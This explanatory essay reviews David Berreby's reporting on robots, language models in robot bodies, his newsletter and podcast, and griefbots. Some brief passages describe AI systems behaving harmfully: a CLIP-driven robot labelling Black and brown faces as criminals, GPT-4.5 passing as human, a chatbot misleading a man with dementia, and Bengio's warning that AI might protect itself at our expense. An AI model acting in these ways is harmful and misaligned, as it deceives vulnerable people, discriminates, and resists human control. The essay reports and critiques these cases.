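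Employers kept telling Berreby that they were using robots because they couldn't find workers. He rightly looked beyond that explanation. Maja Matarić, who designs robots to coach elderly people through their exercises, told him that caregivers are "underpaid and underappreciated" and that robots will have to fill the gap until that changes, which suggests that some of these shortages come from low pay. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu added that tax breaks encourage companies to buy machines even when the machines are no better than workers. In San Pedro, Los Angeles, dockworkers stopped fighting robot cargo handlers in return for retraining for 900 people. A city councilman there doubted that the retraining would do much for his 56-year-old brother-in-law, a longshoreman.

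Berreby concludes that technology can't settle whose preferences should win, and that people will have to decide how, when and where to use robots. Other Knows Best raised the same question, but emphasized the individual rather than the employer and the union.

The headline was premature for some of the machines. Walmart dropped Bossa Nova's robots, which were scanning shelves in 500 of its stores, that November, and Abundant Robotics, whose apple picker appears in the photographs, closed in 2021. The story's account of how people feel about robots has held up better. Berreby reports that military units had held funerals for bomb-clearing robots destroyed in action, so people were already sympathizing with robots like the plucky little one he imagined in 2005.

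### Racism and robots

Two months after the cover story, on November 22, 2020, the *New York Times* published Berreby's "Can We Make Our Robots Less Biased Than We Are?", an article on how roboticists were trying to keep racism out of their machines. A Georgia Tech notice with the same title summarizes the article's question as whether robots could reduce bias in law enforcement or would reinforce the patterns already present in people. Berreby had earlier reported on bias training for police officers, and he was now asking whether a machine might do better.

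Berreby interviewed Odest Chadwicke Jenkins, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, about the field's apparent failure to build systems that are accurate for everyone. The Computing Research Association's *CCC Council Member Chad Jenkins in NYT Article* (2021), to which Jenkins contributed, attributes this to biases against people who don't resemble the "white, male, affluent and able-bodied developers" of most such systems. A police robot built on such systems could repeat the prejudices of people who had never met the suspect. In *Us and Them*, Berreby had argued that human kinds exist only in human minds, but a system trained on people's judgments can keep applying their categories when no person is making the decision.

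## What has he reported about AI since ChatGPT?

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict words. Since then Berreby has mostly written about what happens when such a program gets a body, a personality or the voice of somebody who has died. He has also covered AI's more mundane effects. His site, *Future Imperfect*, lists a piece on how ChatGPT is shaking up white-collar work. In February 2024 he wrote *As Use of A.I. Soars, So Does the Energy and Water It Requires* for Yale Environment 360, about the industry's carbon emissions and its use of millions of gallons of fresh water.

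### Language models in robots

Berreby's main article on robots from this period is *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies*, a feature in the March 2024 issue of Scientific American. It opens with Ishika Singh, a PhD student at the University of Southern California, who wants a robot that can go into an unfamiliar kitchen, make a meal from whatever is in the fridge and set the table. Restaurant robots already cook burgers and dosas, but they do it by repeating the same steps. Conventional programming can't produce the robot Singh wants, because a programmer has to define every action in advance, along with the conditions it needs and the effect it will have, and the robot gets stuck when something unforeseen happens.

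An LLM has much of the background knowledge that the robot lacks. It has processed so many recipes that it can list the steps for a potato hash without being told what a kitchen is. But it learned from descriptions of what people do, so its instructions can assume human abilities, such as hearing, that a robot lacks. Singh and her supervisor, Jesse Thomason, found a model telling their robot to set the microwave timer for five minutes, though the robot couldn't hear a timer and had its own clock. "The language understanding is amazing, and the robots suck," the Brown University roboticist Stefanie Tellex told Berreby, half joking. Google's *Making robots more helpful with language* relates the problem to Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills people find easiest are often the hardest to program.

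Google announced its own attempt, a system called SayCan, in August 2022. Its robot had one arm and a wheeled base, and its actions came from a fixed list it had already learned. According to *Parsing Commands Into Actions*, a technical summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the list had more than 550 kitchen actions, and SayCan scored each one twice. Google's language model PaLM estimated how likely the words for that action were as a response to the request, and a second model estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it in its current situation. SayCan multiplied the two numbers, and the robot carried out the action with the highest result. Berreby describes the language model as choosing alone, which leaves out the second model's estimate.

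In the demonstration Berreby describes, a researcher types that he has just worked out and would like a drink and a snack to recover. The figures here are invented, but the procedure is SayCan's. Suppose PaLM gives "find a water bottle" a score of 0.5, "pick up the water bottle" 0.3 and "find an apple" 0.1. The second model gives both "find" actions 0.9, because the robot can easily go and find things, but gives "pick up" only 0.05, because no bottle is within reach. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.45 for finding the water, 0.015 for picking it up and 0.09 for finding an apple, so the robot goes to find the water. When it reaches the bottle, the second model's score for picking it up rises. After the robot has delivered the water, PaLM accounts for the completed steps, and "find an apple" scores highest. The robot avoids sugary soda because PaLM's training included text about exercise,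 and its own training keeps it from grabbing at a bottle in another room.

Singh and Thomason addressed the same problem with a method called ProgPrompt. They showed the model examples of tasks broken down into steps the robot could perform, such as "go to refrigerator," and had it write new plans as computer code. A virtual robot could carry out nearly all of these plans, and a real robot arm almost always succeeded at simpler sorting tasks. But a robot can carry out a plan without completing the task, and Berreby gives no figure for how often the virtual robot completed its tasks.

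At Princeton, Anirudha Majumdar and his colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to help a robot with tools it had never handled. They asked it to describe the purpose of 27 tools, including a hammer, and used its answers to train a virtual arm. The arm trained with the descriptions picked up a crowbar by the long end, while an arm trained without them reached for the curved end. Majumdar told Berreby that he didn't have a clear answer about how the model represents such knowledge, a problem Berreby had written about in 2015.

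The papers on all three projects came out before ChatGPT, so Berreby is wrong to say that Singh had ChatGPT write ProgPrompt's code. The robot that best fits his headline is a prototype dog from Levatas, a Florida company that makes software for industrial inspection robots. Workers could ask it in ordinary English which readings had been abnormal on its last patrol. Berreby notes that it worked well because nobody at an industrial site was going to ask it about unrelated subjects such as cooking.

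### Is it safe?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and entrepreneur known for his skepticism about LLMs, objected to SayCan even though he found it "incredibly cool." A chatbot that misunderstands a request gives a bad answer, but a robot might act on the misunderstanding. In *What's wrong with Google's new robot*, Marcus warned of machines that "could kill your pet or destroy your home." Berreby also reports Marcus's worry that a robot can do harm even when it understands its instructions perfectly, if the person giving them is malicious.

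SayCan's list of actions partly addresses this problem. Brown University (2022) pointed out that a limited set of tasks helps keep the model's misunderstandings from causing errant behavior, and Marcus credited Google's team with including at least one check. But the list doesn't ensure that the robot performs an allowed action at the right time. A robot that may fetch any bottle in the kitchen can still bring bleach to someone who asked for a drink.

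Thomason responds by giving the language model less control. In his more recent work with Singh, the LLM proposes a plan, and a separate program, written by an expert in the older style of AI, determines how to carry it out. That program specifies every permissible situation and action within a narrow area. Thomason explains that if the LLM proposed putting raw chicken in a pot and dancing around it as the best way to boil potatoes, the program would still require a clean pot filled with water "and no dancing."

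This deals with nonsense very well. But it brings back some of the rigidity Singh was trying to escape, because an expert has to write the rules for each new area. It also can't help much against a harmful request made up of permitted steps. Thomason doesn't treat it as a general solution. He told Berreby that he didn't think LLMs were generally safe in products for the public, and he had rejected a suggestion to use them in technology to assist elderly people.

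In 2022, Andrew Hundt, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues published an experiment that shows why permitted steps aren't enough. They put passport-style photographs of people of different races on blocks on a virtual table, then told a virtual robot to "pack the criminal in the brown box." Nothing in a face shows whether somebody is a criminal, so the robot should have done nothing, or at worst chosen at random. Instead it picked Black and brown faces about 9 percent more often than white ones. Packing a block in a box is an ordinary action for such a robot, so Thomason's planner would allow it unless an expert had thought to rule out that use of the word "criminal."

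Berreby calls the model in that experiment, OpenAI's CLIP, an LLM, but CLIP matches images with text and doesn't converse, so we can't infer from the result how often a robot running on ChatGPT would do the same. The experiment does show a stereotype passing from training data into a robot's movements, which Berreby had worried about in his 2020 article on racism and robots. The refusal matters more than the 9 percent, because a robot that packed faces of every race equally often would still be treating people as criminals for no reason.

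Berreby ends the article with Tellex, who regards an LLM as a distillation of the internet, good and bad. She says that giving one a robot body is "probably one of the safest" uses for it, compared with writing phishing emails or fake news. This ending is surprising because Berreby's own newsletter recommends Marcus as a lucid and well-informed skeptic. Berreby reasons that robots are still too clumsy to be dangerous. Karol Hausman, who worked on SayCan and co-founded the company Physical Intelligence, told him that the real bottleneck was opening drawers and moving objects, where language hadn't helped much. But if clumsiness keeps people safe, they become less safe as robot hands improve, which Berreby acknowledges by saying that we needn't worry "yet."

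Robots' hands have improved since then, but less than their legs. In February 2026, humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed a synchronized martial arts routine with human dancers at a televised gala in Beijing, as Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* describes. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that robots can now do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person, but still can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. He says that more than 100 companies make humanoids and that hardly any of the machines do useful work.

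The software has changed more fundamentally. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In 2025 Physical Intelligence used one to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes new to its robot. Such a model isn't restricted to a list of approved actions, as SayCan was to its 550, so it is more flexible but lacks the safeguard that the list provided.

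### Robots for the Rest of Us

Berreby's newsletter and podcast, Robots for the Rest of Us, covers the same machines from the user's point of view. The podcast dates from about March 2024, when its first listed guest was Chris Nielsen of Levatas, according to Podcatr's *Robots for the Rest of Us Podcast*. It is less clear when the newsletter began. Reletter counts 89 issues, some free and some for paying subscribers.

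It aims to help the people who build robots and the people who live with them understand each other. Berreby's episode notes for the *Robots for the Rest of Us Podcast* contrast an engineer, who wants to know whether a machine can do something twice as fast, with a buyer, who wants to know what happens if somebody moves the table. When the two don't talk, the result is often what he calls MORD, the "moment of robotic disappointment," when an excited user finds that a robot does much less than she expected. He discussed MORD in October 2024 with Odest Chadwicke Jenkins, the Michigan roboticist he had interviewed about bias, who had experienced it himself.

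A month later he talked to Charlie Kemp, whose company, Hello Robot, makes a 50-pound wheeled machine called Stretch. It doesn't look like a person, and its users often want simpler things from it than its engineers imagined. If a robot can scratch an itch, a paralyzed person has one less thing to ask of a caregiver. Henry Evans, who is quadriplegic, has used a Stretch to play with his granddaughter. Berreby expected home robots in the next few years to look more like Stretch than like the humanoids Elon Musk was promising, and so far he has been right.

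The newsletter's other recurring idea is that people see robots with double vision. They know a robot is metal and plastic, but they also feel that it might be sad after working so hard all day. In September 2024 Berreby explored this with Christopher Grobe, an English professor who studies performance, by comparing robots with actors. People watching *Beetlejuice* see both the character and Michael Keaton without getting confused. On this view, it may not matter whether a robot has emotions if it can perform them well enough to move its audience.

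The comparison is helpful but limited, because an actor's audience has chosen to watch a performance and knows when it will end. In February 2025 Berreby discussed a harder case with Anat Perry, a neuroscientist at the Hebrew University. Users of a mental health platform had rated supportive messages highly until they learned that GPT-3 had written them. Perry calls this the "empathy paradox," and Berreby concludes that people sometimes want another person's effort as well as good advice. These users had no double vision when they first read the messages, because nobody had told them a machine was involved. A California legislator had just introduced a bill to stop AI systems from posing as human therapists, and Berreby asked how much people can manage for themselves and how much help they need from laws and social norms. A month earlier he had interviewed the data scientist Wes Chaar about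 a similar problem with privacy. Chaar wants people to keep control of their information even after they share it with an AI assistant.

On May 22, 2025, at a robotics conference with some 7,000 participants, Berreby interviewed Ameca, a humanoid robot made by the British company Engineered Arts. It has gray rubber skin and a mobile face, and it answered him in an eerily calm voice. He involuntarily reacted in some of the ways he would when talking to a person, but he came away "cautiously optimistic." He guessed that humanlike robots may mislead people less than text-based AI does, because a robot's body is a constant reminder that it isn't a person, while a text from an AI system looks just like a friend's and appears on the same screen.

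Good evidence supports the part of this claim about text. In a study that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, released that March, participants held five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, they took it for the human 73 percent of the time. The part about robots is based on one short meeting with one of Ameca's several personas. Engineered Arts had deliberately given the robot skin that doesn't look human, but another company could choose skin that does.

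A bigger problem is that a machine can manipulate people who don't mistake it for a person. Berreby had written in 2020 about soldiers who held funerals for bomb-clearing robots, and they knew the robots were machines. If double vision is real, someone who knows that Ameca is a machine may still do what it asks in order to spare its feelings.

The Ameca interview was still the podcast's latest episode in March 2026. The newest newsletter issue in Reletter's listing followed the Los Angeles protests of June 2025, when rioters burned Waymo's driverless cars. In it, Berreby asks what people are really attacking when they attack a robot. The issue listed before it comes closest to the debate about AI risk. There he explains why Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, wants AI to be less like us. Bengio had argued that systems trained to imitate people and pursue goals might learn to protect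 themselves at our expense, and he proposed building AI that explains the world without pursuing goals. Berreby titled the issue "More on the Need for Inhuman AI." Ten years earlier he had used "inhuman" for errors that nobody could understand, but here he used it for something he thought people needed. Neither listing shows any work from 2026, though Scientific American still mentioned the newsletter in his biography in November 2025.

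### Griefbots

For *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?*, a feature in Scientific American's December 2025 issue, Berreby tested double vision on himself by re-creating his father as a griefbot, an AI program made to converse like a particular person who has died. His father was born in an Algiers slum in 1927 and had been dead for 12 years.

Berreby used Project December, which the video game designer Jason Rohrer created in 2020, to make a chatbot of his father. He gave it about a dozen of his father's emails and letters and a 100-word description of his father's personality and relationships. A language model supplied everything else, so the "Dadbot" sometimes sounded generic. It referred to "the Parkinson's that plagued my later years," a phrase out of a news story. When Berreby asked why his father had always been so selfish, the bot replied, in his father's role, that he had grown up fighting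 for his share and hadn't known how to stop. Berreby objected that a street confrontation was no model for talking to a wife or child, and the bot answered that it was hard to unlearn things that had kept him alive.

That did sound like his father, and Berreby thought it a fair point. He went on to say things he would never have said to the real man. He came to think he had constructed his bitter account of their relationship partly to flatter himself. He still thought he was mostly right, but he felt more empathy than usual. "It did me no harm. It might have done some good," he writes, and he ends the article optimistic about digital ghosts.

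The best support for that optimism beyond his own experience is a 2023 study by Anna Xygkou of the University of Kent, the Memphis psychologist Robert Neimeyer and five colleagues. They interviewed ten grieving people who had used such chatbots. The mourners rated the bots above even close friends, because the bots never became impatient or suggested that it was time to move on. Users also seemed more able to socialize normally, because they no longer worried about burdening anybody, though the researchers had expected them to withdraw from other people. None of the users was confused about what they were talking to.

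Xygkou says that the bots "worked for these 10 people," and the evidence doesn't show much more than that. The study had no comparison group, so some of the mourners might have recovered just as well without a bot. People whom a griefbot has upset may also be less willing to use one for long or to discuss it with researchers. Undark's *Do 'Griefbots' Help Mourners Deal With Loss?* (2024) argued a year before Berreby's feature that evidence of a benefit was missing, and ten interviews add little. Individual stories are also mixed. The Common Reader's *My Mother the Griefbot* quotes a woman who used to talk to her father in her head and found, after using a bot, that she no longer could: "It's almost like he lives in the Dadbot now."

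The most serious warning is in Berreby's own article. Mary-Frances O'Connor, a psychologist at the University of Arizona who studies grief and the brain, says that the brain encodes a loving relationship as everlasting, so a mourner has to learn slowly that the person is gone. In the first shock of loss, many people are convinced that the dead person is still present, and in one study about a third felt that the person had contacted them. A bot that replies could reinforce that belief. Neimeyer adds that the 7 to 10 percent of mourners who are persistently anxious about relationships may be prone to something like addiction.

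Berreby was in neither group, as far as his article shows. O'Connor and her colleagues asked widows and widowers to track their feelings, and found that thoughts of a spouse at first brought more grief than usual, but after two years most people reported less than average. Berreby mentions in his opening lines that 12 years had passed since his own loss, but he doesn't discuss how this affects his conclusion. His experiment suggests that a griefbot can help somebody think about an old, unresolved relationship. It offers very little evidence about a widow in her first month, who may want the bot far more than he did.

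He explained his optimism further on the Scientific American podcast *How AI Is Transforming the Grieving Process*, released on November 12, 2025. He had tried three or four ways of making a bot, and had noticed that most people who condemned the idea had never used one. "People are not stupid," he said, meaning that they don't text with an imitation grandfather for 20 minutes and then wonder if he is a real ghost. In the feature, he cites the cartoonist Amy Kurzweil and the philosopher Daniel Story, who argue that users engage with a bot as they would with a character in a novel. But he also mentions a 76-year-old man with dementia whom a chatbot misled into believing that he was texting a real woman. Even if most people may be able to keep the bot and a real person separate in their minds, companies will still sell bots to those who can't.

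Berreby also suggested that griefbots are less likely than invented companions to flatter their users, because a bot that doesn't resemble the dead person won't convince anybody. This check is weaker than it sounds, because the bot's picture of his father came largely from Berreby himself, and the bot could not correct the 100 words if they were unfair.

But his optimism was conditional. He said on the podcast that companies should offer griefbots as a way to explore feelings or be creative. He said they shouldn't promise to reproduce a loved one perfectly or use the tactics that keep people on social media, which O'Connor also singles out as a danger. "I'm not sure it will be, but it could be done right," he said. His own article gives a reason for doubt when it quotes the marketing of a start-up called Seance AI, which promises that "love endures beyond the veil."
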